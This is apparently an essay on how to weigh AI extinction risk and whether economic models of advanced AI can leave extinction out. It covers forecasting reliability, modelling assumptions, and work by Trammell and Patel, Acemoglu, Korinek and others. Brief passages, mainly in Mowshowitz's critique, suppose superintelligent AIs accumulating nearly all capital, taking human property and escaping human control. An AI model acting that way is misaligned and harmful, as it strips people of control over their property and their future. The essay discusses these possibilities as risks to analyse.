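If the risk of extinction is several per cent, the case for prioritising it also no longer depends on the far future. Each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, somewhat more than the number who die each year from all causes. That is more than enough to make extinction a top priority, but a sufficiently good health programme could compete with it. The claim that extinction outweighs all other concerns still depends on astronomical numbers of future people, and the doubts about those numbers still apply.

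### Probabilities that nobody can check

This reply assumes that the risk is several per cent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but deny that anyone has good grounds for such a number. They argue that a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, and that all three fail for AI.

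Inductive estimates rely on past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

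Deductive estimates rely on a trusted model of how something works, and we have one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit, even though nobody has observed one. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption is right, it can't be used to predict whether people will keep control.

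That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament they consider the best exercise of this kind, well-informed people's estimates differed by a factor of at least 100, and few of them changed their minds after months of argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is almost no evidence of how well they handle rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who knows it too but never gives a number below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability 10,000 times too high. If the two forecast different sets of events and we judge them by the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors, we would need about a trillion forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which is better. By a rough calculation, giving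 both the same questions would reduce that to about 100,000, which is still far more than anyone answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Another common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher probabilities.

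Their conclusion is about public policy, and they don't mind if researchers make such forecasts or companies use them. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, owes those people a better explanation than a guess.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers are also forecasting, since calling the risk "negligible" is a vague estimate. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that nuclear war has no good set of past cases either, and governments still have to plan for it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote that it would not, while Metaculus's combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably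 accept this as evidence in favour of forecasting wars, since wars are far more common than extinctions.

Her argument about implied numbers is harder to answer. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. At $4,000 a life, the same money could save 2.5 million people from malaria. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the expected number of lives saved by the rule is 800 million times the risk, so the rule does more good than the malaria spending if the risk is above about 0.3%. A government that has to choose between the two will act as if the risk were either above or below 0.3%, even if no official states a number.

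People who have studied the question give estimates on both sides of 0.3%, so their unreliability matters a great deal here. If the rule cost $10 million, it would be worth having at any risk above 0.0003%, and the government could approve it without settling the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Hickman asks which range they mean, because choosing a range is also a judgement about probability.

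They also believe that restricting AI could increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander objects that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that, if we know so little, we can't be confident that restrictions would backfire either. His objection means that governments can't treat doing nothing as the neutral choice, though it doesn't show that they should restrict AI.

### Surviving and flourishing

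Even a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction wouldn't settle whether preventing it should come first. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), Will MacAskill argues that if we will probably survive but probably won't create a very good future, improving the future may matter more than making survival more likely.

The comparison calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that we survive by how good the future will be if we do, measured as a share of the best we could achieve. If the chance of surviving is 80% and the future would then be 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

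Nobody can do either of these completely, so smaller changes are more relevant. An extra percentage point on the chance of survival adds 0.1 points, while an extra percentage point on the quality of the future adds 0.8. But raising either by a tenth, which would take survival from 80% to 88% or quality from 10% to 11%, adds the same amount. So the figure of 36 reflects how much room there is for improvement, but doesn't measure which improvement is easier to make.

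It also depends heavily on the 10%, which is even harder to check than a probability of extinction. The 10% figure makes most sense if value has no practical ceiling, so that a pleasant world of ten billion people falls far short of a galaxy full of flourishing lives. Someone who avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on value might think the pleasant world is already 90% as good as possible. In that case, making survival certain gains 18 points, while perfecting the future gains eight.

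Another reply is that extinction is very hard to reverse, while later generations can undo a reform of laws or values, or introduce it themselves if we fail to. Later events may therefore be more likely to cancel the effects of improving institutions than those of preventing extinction. In Tarsney's model, if people settle other stars, a tenfold higher rate of such events can reduce the expected benefit by a factor of 10,000, which would easily outweigh a 36-fold advantage. Thorstad adds that if humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, improving the long-run future is worth less too.

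Advanced AI could weaken Tarsney's reply by making institutions far more durable, as in Greaves and MacAskill's example of an authoritarian regime that AI makes permanent. If institutions can become permanent, who holds wealth and power could matter as much as whether anyone survives. Studying who would hold them requires assuming that people survive.

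## When leaving extinction out of a model changes its answer

Some economic models that assume people survive still give the right advice, while others give the opposite, depending mostly on whether the choice under study changes the risk of extinction.

Call the choice *a*. It might be a tax rate, a research budget or the speed at which a country develops AI. Let p(a) be the probability of extinction if we choose *a*, and U(a) the value of the future if we survive. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the choice is

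V(a) = (1 − p(a)) × U(a)

A model that leaves extinction out contains only U(a). Suppose the risk is 10% whatever we choose. Then V(a) is 0.9 × U(a) for every option, so the option with the highest U also has the highest V. A tax system worth 100 beats one worth 95 whether or not we count the risk, because 90 is more than 85.5. The ranking is the same if the risk is 1% or 70%. An economist who ignores a risk that the policy can't affect will be too optimistic about the future but will still pick the right policy.

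If the choice does affect the risk, a small increase in *a* changes expected value at the rate

(1 − p(a)) × U′(a) − p′(a) × U(a)

where U′(a) and p′(a) are the rates at which U and p rise as *a* rises. The term p′(a) × U(a) is the extra risk multiplied by everything we would lose, and a model that leaves extinction out has nothing in its place. An economist using such a model would keep raising *a* until U′(a) reached zero. If p′(a) is positive there, that is too far, because the last few steps added risk and almost no benefit.

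Suppose the future is worth 100 if we survive and the risk of extinction is 10%, so the expected value is 90. A new policy would raise the value of surviving to 102. If it also raised the risk to 12%, the expected value would be 0.88 × 102, or 89.8, and we would be slightly better off without the policy. The policy is worth having only if it adds less than about 1.8 percentage points of risk.

Including the value of later generations adds 10,000 to the total, whether or not the policy is adopted. The policy then raises the total from 10,100 to 10,102, and the most extinction risk it can add and still be worth having falls to about 0.018 percentage points, or one chance in 5,600. In a model that leaves extinction out, the policy still looks like a good idea after the extra 10,000 is included, because it still adds 2.

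This is a problem for the defense of such models that most policies barely affect the risk of extinction. Nobody can estimate a research subsidy's effect on that risk to within a fiftieth of a percentage point. So if a policy could plausibly change how fast or how carefully people build AI, and we care about later generations anywhere near this much, we can't use a model without extinction to decide whether to adopt it.

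But the example is also a problem for people who call the models worthless because so much is at stake. The 10,000 is multiplied by the change in risk, so if a policy has no effect on the risk, even adding 10^16 future lives would not change the ranking of policies. A critic therefore needs some reason to think that the policy changes the risk, and some idea of whether it raises or lowers it. A policy that makes us slightly poorer could also make us safer, and a model without extinction would then undervalue it.

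The limit is this strict only because the policy's benefits are small compared with the whole future. If the policy also made later generations 2% better off, the total would rise from 10,100 to 10,302 and the limit would return to about 1.8 points. Someone who thinks a reform will permanently improve institutions can therefore accept much more risk than someone who expects its benefits to fade within decades.

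Permanent loss of control is harder to fit into the formula than extinction. People might live on under AI systems they don't control, and how well they live might depend on choices we make now. The value of their lives would then vary with the policy, so an economist couldn't set it to zero.

### Survival as evidence

An economist who assumes survival needs forecasts that are conditional on survival, even if a policy has no effect on the risk. Humanity's survival would be evidence about how advanced AI arrived, just as we can infer from a climber's safe return that the weather on the mountain was probably not too bad.

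Suppose fast and slow AI development are equally likely, and the risk of extinction is 60% if development is fast and 10% if it is slow. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AI develops fast in 500, and humanity survives in 200 of those. It develops slowly in the other 500, and humanity survives in 450. Fast development therefore has a probability of 50% overall, but 31% (200 out of 650) given survival.

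If the economy grows by 20% a year with fast AI and 4% with slow AI, expected growth is 12% overall and 8.9% given that humanity survives. A model that assumes survival but uses the 12% forecast is inconsistent, because that forecast includes growth in scenarios where humanity goes extinct.

This kind of mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose a pension reform would do 10 units more good than the present system if AI is slow and 12 units less if it is fast. If we treat the two as equally likely, the reform loses one unit on average. But the reform matters only if people survive to draw their pensions, and given survival, the probability is 0.69 that AI is slow and 0.31 that it is fast. With those probabilities the reform gains 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 12, or about 3.2 units on average, so it is the better choice.

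This correction depends on the ratio of the chances of surviving fast and slow AI, not on how likely extinction is overall. If those chances were 4% and 9% instead of 40% and 90%, fast AI would still have a probability of 31% given survival. But somebody has to estimate the ratio, and it isn't obvious which chance is higher. If slow development were more dangerous, perhaps because it gave reckless rivals time to catch up, survival would be evidence that development had been fast.

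Factors other than growth might differ too. If humanity survives mainly in worlds where governments tightly control AI, then a model that assumes survival should probably also assume more regulation, and less private ownership of computing power, than we would otherwise expect. If humanity survives mainly because AI turns out to be easy to control, private ownership might look much as it does today.

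### Three ways to assume survival

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He even held that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". By that standard, we couldn't object to a model of AI merely because it leaves out extinction.

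The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption, and that Friedman's dictum is false of all three.

A negligibility assumption, in Musgrave's terms, states that some factor has too little effect to matter. We can ignore the air when we calculate how fast a metal ball falls from a roof, but not when we drop a feather. A domain assumption states where a theory applies. A theory of how things fall in a vacuum may be correct, but it doesn't apply to feathers in air. A heuristic assumption simplifies the early steps of an argument. An astronomer might first work out a planet's orbit as if only the sun pulled on it, and add the pull of the other planets later.

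"Assume no extinction" could be any of these, and each needs a different defence.

Leaving extinction out as a negligibility assumption means assuming that counting it wouldn't change the answer. This is a claim about how much the policy changes the risk, whatever the size of the risk itself. A 50% risk of extinction may be negligible when we compare two pension systems, but a 0.1% risk isn't negligible if the policy would double it and the future is worth 10,100, as in the earlier example. Because the claim can be false, anyone who relies on it should give reasons to believe it.

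If the absence of extinction is a domain assumption, a model's results hold only in worlds where humanity survives. Even a 90% risk of extinction wouldn't refute them. But we couldn't use them to forecast what will happen, or to choose a policy that affects whether humanity survives.

Leaving extinction out as a heuristic assumption commits the economist to very little. It is reasonable to work out how wealth accumulates under full automation before adding the risk of extinction, but the conclusion is provisional until somebody adds that risk and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

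Musgrave suspected that economists facing criticism slide from one kind of assumption to another without anyone noticing. An assumption begins as a claim that something is negligible, becomes a statement about where the theory applies, and ends up as a mere simplification. For example, an economist might recommend a subsidy for AI research because extinction is too unlikely to matter. When a critic shows that the subsidy could raise the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the economist answers that the model only describes worlds in which humanity survives. When the critic points out that those worlds probably have slower AI than the model assumes, the economist says that the model is only a first step. All three positions are respectable, but only the first would justify the subsidy, so an economist who has abandoned it no longer has grounds for the recommendation.

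An assumption can be harmless when a model is used for one purpose and make it unsuitable for another. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, calls an assumption "critical" if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. In *Rights and wrongs of economic modelling* (2018), the philosopher Uskali Mäki connects this to Musgrave's idea by defining a critical assumption as one whose lack of realism isn't negligible for the conclusion. He uses Rodrik's example of cigarettes, where economists hardly need to know how competitive the market is to predict how a tax will change the price, but do need to know it to predict how a price cap will change the supply. A growth model without extinction might likewise be good enough for studying how automation affects wages, but useless for deciding how fast to automate.

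Critical assumptions are especially dangerous if nobody states them. In the 1980s and 1990s, many economists recommended freeing markets on the basis of models that work only where certain social, legal and political institutions exist, but that left those institutions out. Mäki repeats Rodrik's example of post-Soviet Russia, where the institutions were missing and the results were disastrous. An economist who specifies who owns the machines after AGI, but not why anyone will respect that ownership, is taking a similar risk.

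### Learning from models that everyone knows are false

Even if the domain is clear and the policy doesn't affect the risk, the model will be false in many ways. Nobody believes that machines will do all the work or that every investor will be perfectly rational, so it isn't obvious why we should learn anything from a model that assumes such things.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian wrote in *Economic Models* (1978) that every economic model lets us deduce what would happen if its assumptions were true. The simplest reason to care about the result is that the assumptions may be close enough to the truth to make the conclusions roughly true as well. Mathematics can prove that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but showing that the assumptions are close enough to the truth requires evidence from outside the model.

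Gibbard and Varian also describe models that work more like caricatures, deliberately exaggerating one feature of the world to show its effect. The economist Michael Spence, for example, studied how people use college degrees to prove their ability to employers, starting with a model in which education doesn't make anyone more productive. He didn't think this was even roughly true, but it let him separate the effect of proving one's ability from the effect of learning. A model in which machines do all the work and nobody dies could similarly isolate the effect of automation on who owns wealth.

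The danger is that the result comes from the exaggeration. Gibbard and Varian suggest checking for this by exaggerating in different ways and seeing whether the conclusion stays the same. For example, the standard model of an industry assumes that every firm maximises its profits perfectly. In other models, managers make mistakes but badly run firms go out of business, and the industry ends up behaving in much the same way, which is some reason to trust the result.

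They disagree with Friedman about what to do in new situations. Economists could perhaps judge a model by its past predictions if they only wanted to predict next year's wheat price, but they often want to know what will happen after a big change, when past predictions are a poor guide. Then their only reason to trust a model's conclusions is that its assumptions are accurate. Few changes would be bigger than the arrival of AGI, and no model of an economy with AGI has a record of successful predictions. So Friedman's standard is little help here, and critics are right to examine the assumptions.

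The economist Robert Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, thinks that Gibbard and Varian don't fully explain how we draw conclusions about the world from a model. One of his examples is George Akerlof's model of used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are, and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p* for it. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

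Almost all economists think they learned something important from Akerlof's model of the used-car market, namely that trade tends to shrink when sellers know more than buyers. They think this even though the model is plainly wrong as a forecast, since people buy used cars every day.

Sugden's explanation is that Akerlof invented a world that could have been real. If we see racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we expect to find it in Cleveland, because we think similar forces are at work. Sugden argues that we can reason from an imaginary city to a real one in the same way if the imaginary city is believable. The economist Thomas Schelling made such a city from coins on a grid of 64 squares. Each coin moves if too few of its neighbours, say fewer than a third, are of its own kind. Sharp segregation soon appears, even though this rule lets a coin stay where most of its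 neighbours are of a different kind. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

Sugden compares a believable model to a realistic novel. The events never happened, but the characters act in character, and the assumptions fit together and agree with what we know about how the world works. This standard is hard for models of advanced AI to meet. Suppose a model contains machines that can do every job, including those of soldiers, judges and police officers, and human owners who keep all their property for centuries. There may be a good explanation of why the machines or the people who command them never take that property, but without one the model isn't believable. Getting the same result with a different growth rate or tax rate doesn't help, because every version still lacks that explanation.

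Even a believable model is only one of many, or as Rodrik puts it in *Second thoughts on economics rules*, "It's a model, not *the* model". Economists rarely discard old models, and he thinks they are right, because a model that fails in one place or decade may work in another. His example is Keynesian models, which economists found unhelpful during the supply shocks of the 1970s and useful again after the 2008 financial crisis. On this view, we can keep models with and without extinction and choose between them according to the question.

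Choosing the right model is a separate skill, and Rodrik complains that economists get little training in it. He agrees with Mäki that a model should come with a commentary on what it is about and what it is for. He also thinks economists often drop their caveats in public. A nuclear physicist may understand particles perfectly and still give bad advice about nuclear weapons, because good advice also requires knowledge of international relations and bureaucratic politics. Similarly, an economist might prove something about who would own the capital after AGI and still give bad advice about whether we should hurry to build AGI.

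### Planning on favourable premises

People also use conditional reasoning to decide what to do. Someone who knows that their idea for making AI safe will work only if AI turns out to be easy to control may argue that we should assume it will be, since otherwise we are all dead anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who expects AI to kill everyone, warned against this argument in his 2022 essay "Death With Dignity". His most basic objection is that humanity is unlikely to survive that way. If it does survive, he expects the cause to be unforeseen good luck, which only people who have kept facing the facts will be able to use. He thinks an expected-value argument could justify at most one assumption of this kind, but in practice people don't stop at one. When they find another discouraging fact, they assume that away too, for the same reason,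 and they don't keep count. After five independent assumptions with a 50% chance each, the world they are planning for has about a 3% chance of being real. Kulveit makes the same point about economics with the calculation about ten modelling assumptions.

The argument can fail even with a single assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is easy to control. One plan would raise our chance of survival by 30 percentage points if AI is easy to control and do nothing if it is hard. Another would raise it by 10 points either way. Anyone who assumes that AI is easy to control will choose the first plan, even though it adds only six points on average and the second adds ten. It is safe to ignore a possibility only if our choice makes no difference there. In this example we aren't all dead anyway if AI is hard to control, because the second plan would still raise our chance of survival.

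*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, borrows the card-game idea of "outs", the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. If only an ace can save you, you should play as if the next card will be an ace. The reply concedes that people may fool themselves into planning around comfortable but unlikely events. The advice is sound if the player has checked that only an ace will do, but in AI safety that kind of check is very hard.

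Playing for the ace also doesn't require believing that it will come. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* warns that people who talk themselves into a hopeful belief are likely to get other things wrong as a result. For example, a player who expected the ace might borrow money to raise the bet.

Ignoring extinction is mostly safe when modeling personal saving, because one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives and are worth nothing if it doesn't. But the size of the risk still affects how much to save. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility divides a sum between spending now and spending after AGI, and cares equally about both. If survival is certain, they should save half. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies first, they should save 47%. At 50% they should save a third, and at 90% they should save 9%. Because utility is logarithmic, these shares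 don't depend on the return on savings.

The same reasoning doesn't work for a government that wants to encourage saving, if much of the money would go to companies racing to build AGI. One saver can treat the risk of extinction as fixed, but a whole country's savings might change it.

It is also less safe for a saver to ignore worlds in which people survive but lose their property. Savings are worthless there too, but the saver still needs to eat. Shares might then be worth less than useful skills, friends or a vote, which someone who planned only for worlds where property is secure would have had no reason to invest in.

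## Economic models of AI that leave extinction out, and the dispute over them

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or heavy taxes stop it, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which machines can do all human work. Their essay leaves extinction out, and several critics use it to show what they think is wrong with such models.

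### Hammers, hands and robots

The argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If the rich keep buying hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable, so wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any owner who digs another oasis gets richer, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before. Robots that can do everything a worker does don't need workers to use them, so they stay useful however many there are.

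Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If σ is below 1, capital and labour are complements, like hammers and hands. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. In the usual textbook formula, capital's income divided by labour's income is proportional to

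(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and the amount of capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 2.1, and capital's share of income rises to 68%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its starting value and capital's share falls to 6%. The table shows the other effects, in multiples of the starting level.

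| σ | Capital's share of income | Output | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

With σ at 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn a quarter of their former income. With σ at 2, they take two-thirds of a much larger total, and another tenfold increase in capital would raise their share to 87%. Wages still rise in every row, and Trammell and Patel accept that wages may be very high after full automation. But the table holds technology fixed, and a new machine that takes over people's work can also push wages down.

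Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that σ has been below 1 in the past. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if labour limits production. With full automation, labour would no longer limit production, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%.

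Growth would change too. If machines can build more machines without human help, output is simply some number *B* times the amount of capital, and the economy grows each year by

s × B − d

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and *d* is the share of machines that wear out. With *s* at 30% and *d* at 10%, the economy grows by 5% a year if *B* is 0.5 and by 20% if *B* is 1. A single improvement in technology would therefore raise the growth rate permanently. Rich economies have grown at a roughly steady rate despite two centuries of improvements, which is another reason to think that labour has been the bottleneck so far.

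### Who inherits and who pays tax

Income from capital is much less equal than income from work. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75, and shares in public companies over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation, income inequality might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

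They expect it to go even higher, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 15%, the first will be 70 times as large after a century. Today, heirs squander old fortunes and entrepreneurs build new ones, but after full automation, machines that somebody already owns would do the entrepreneurs' work. Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones, because their fast growth now comes from giving underused workers better equipment.

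They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances, with as much international coordination as possible. It would slow growth more than such a tax does now, because saving would drive growth directly. Capital would also leave high-tax countries faster. If investors put all their new money into a low-tax country, they would have twice as much there as in the high-tax country after about a decade at an interest rate of 5%, but after a year at 100%. Taxing only land and other natural resources wouldn't raise enough, since these earn about 5% of world income.

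A government would have to be able to collect this tax from people who own nearly everything, including the robots. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needs the voters' labour, because the ability to do damage, for instance with engineered viruses, also gives people power. A comment under their essay objects that such viruses endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that feared this kind of blackmail would also have a reason to want fewer people.

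Trammell and Patel present this as a conditional argument and make no claims about when AGI will arrive. But they also write that "we will wake up in it one day", advise readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible, and recommend a tax policy. The conditional argument is sound within its limits, but the prediction and the advice also require its premises to be true.

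### Four other models

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity by multiplying the share of work it would affect by the average cost saving on that work. He assumed that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. At an average saving of 14.4%, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, and their middle estimate was about ten times as high.

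Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of the first chatbots, and his formula works only if the changes are small. He treated AI as a tool that makes some existing tasks a little cheaper. Leaving extinction out of a model of such a tool is harmless, since few people feared it would take over the world. But we can learn little from his estimate about AI that can do most work. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which the economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated just 30% of useful tasks.

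In a 2025 chapter, Pascual Restrepo models the economy after AGI arrives. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could do without. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages stop rising with the economy but don't collapse. They settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power needed to do a bookkeeper's job could earn $30 an hour in another use, an hour of bookkeeping is worth $30, because hiring the bookkeeper frees up that computing power.

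This result assumes that humans survive and that a person can work alongside machines as smoothly as another machine could. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell agreed that the second assumption may be false, because people could reduce the speed or quality of a production line built for AI. A firm might then refuse to hire a bookkeeper even for no pay.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, answer that it probably won't, at least in the next 10–15 years. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% a year would double incomes in fifteen years, while 16.6% would multiply them by ten.

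They show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, then list the other conditions such growth would require. AI must automate work quickly throughout the economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on things that still need human workers or scarce materials. Somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI must speed up research, and cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much value. Moll and Imas have bet that American income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

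The condition about cyber incidents is the closest their list comes to a catastrophe. Leaving out extinction hardly matters for their purpose, since it would also prevent double-digit growth in human incomes. Adding it can only strengthen an argument that a boom is unlikely, though it could undermine one that predicts a boom.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, trace three possible paths for the American economy to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In the model, AI automates or assists with a growing share of office and professional work. Some displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, such as nursing or electrical work, and unemployment rises because changing occupations is slow. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but capital's share of income rises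 because AI moves tasks from workers to machines.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the size of the economy and labour's share in each scenario, and we can work out the rest of this table from those two figures. Dollar amounts are in trillions.

| US economy in 2030 | Without AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income (GDP) | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
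| Labour's share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Income of workers | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Income from capital | 13.4 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 24.3 |

Workers as a group get about $20 trillion in every column. In the extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15% a year, the owners of capital get all of the extra $11 trillion. The model doesn't cover who those owners will be, and it leaves out advanced robots.

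It also leaves out catastrophe, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. They list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit, ahead of politics, business cycles and financial crises, and say that all of these could be important in any of the scenarios. The public version carries a similar disclaimer near the end. One of the economists, Charles Jones, has built separate models in which AI can cause extinction.

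The omission probably matters much more in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Anthropic expects that the extreme scenario would require AI that improves itself, and many people fear that such AI would lead to a loss of control. Adding catastrophe to the model might change that scenario beyond recognition, while hardly changing the modest one. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

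In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), co-author Peter McCrory says that scenarios are useful for planning because "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". If that agency includes how fast companies develop AI, the choice of speed could change the risk of extinction. The model leaves that risk out, so it can't be used to make that choice. It is better suited to deciding how generous unemployment insurance should be if the extreme scenario arrives.

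### Sound reasoning about an implausible world

Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't dispute the logic of Trammell and Patel's essay. He lists their stated premises, such as high returns on capital and machines that can replace all labour, and adds several that he thinks they left unstated: that humanity survives and thrives, that people still own most of the capital and make sensible decisions in a world full of minds more capable than theirs, and that private property remains secure on any scale, up to whole galaxies. Given all these premises, he says, it is "basic math" that inequality grows without limit.

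He objects that AI capable enough to satisfy the stated premises would probably make the unstated ones false. Assumptions about property are one example. If AIs can't own anything, it is hard to see how they could trade and sign contracts in an economy that they largely run. If they can own property, they will probably invest better than people do and end up with nearly all the capital, even if every court respects human property. He also thinks AIs might eventually take what people still own. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

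Mowshowitz then accepts the premises anyway, and his argument within them is useful. He separates poverty from inequality, which call for different taxes. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as everyone produces today, enough to make every person comfortable. It would do almost nothing to stop a few families from owning most of the rest. Patel thinks that outcome would still be unjust, while Mowshowitz would accept it if he had a thousand times his present wealth and didn't age. Mowshowitz also points out that an inheritance tax would raise little if rich people no longer died.

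Economists who accepted the premises also improved the argument. Several objected that a consumption tax would do less harm than a capital tax. Trammell and Patel later added a note agreeing that, where capital drives growth, a flat consumption tax whose revenue the state pays out equally to everyone causes no inefficiency in the simplest case. But this tax wouldn't prevent ownership from becoming concentrated, so they kept their own proposal. Someone who refused to discuss any world in which people keep their property would have had no reason to work this out.

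But these results matter only if there is a real chance of a world roughly like the essay's. Mowshowitz sees no path to one, even if engineers solve every technical problem of making AI safe. He mostly values the exercise as an interesting argument and as a way to get economists to take advanced AI seriously.

### Ten assumptions at 60%

Jan Kulveit criticizes economists more generally, citing Acemoglu's paper and Trammell's essay as examples. He accepts narrow models with clearly marked limits, as well as broader work that follows each question wherever it leads, from property to government to military power. He objects when people present narrow work as if it were broad. The paper contains careful mathematics, but the summaries and social media posts that spread its conclusions leave out the conditions.

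Trammell and Patel's essay fits this description in part. Its stated aim is narrow, but its predictions and advice to investors are broader. Korinek and colleagues do better because they attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say what they left out. Kulveit named Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids the mistake months before their paper appeared.

His calculation that ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, have only a 0.6% chance of all being right is weaker than his general point, because the assumptions probably aren't independent. For example, if AIs remain tools, they also won't own capital, reshape what people want or take over the work of government.

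Suppose there is an even chance that AI stays fairly tame, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of being right if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is about 17%, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure.

A wrong assumption also doesn't always reverse the conclusion. If each one does so only a quarter of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of them does, even if they are all independent. And if every wrong assumption did reverse a yes-or-no answer, a second one would reverse it back, so the answer would be right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

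Moll and Imas's argument has the same form. If their five conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance, the probability of explosive growth would be 8%. But fast automation and automated research would probably arrive together, so the probability could be much higher.

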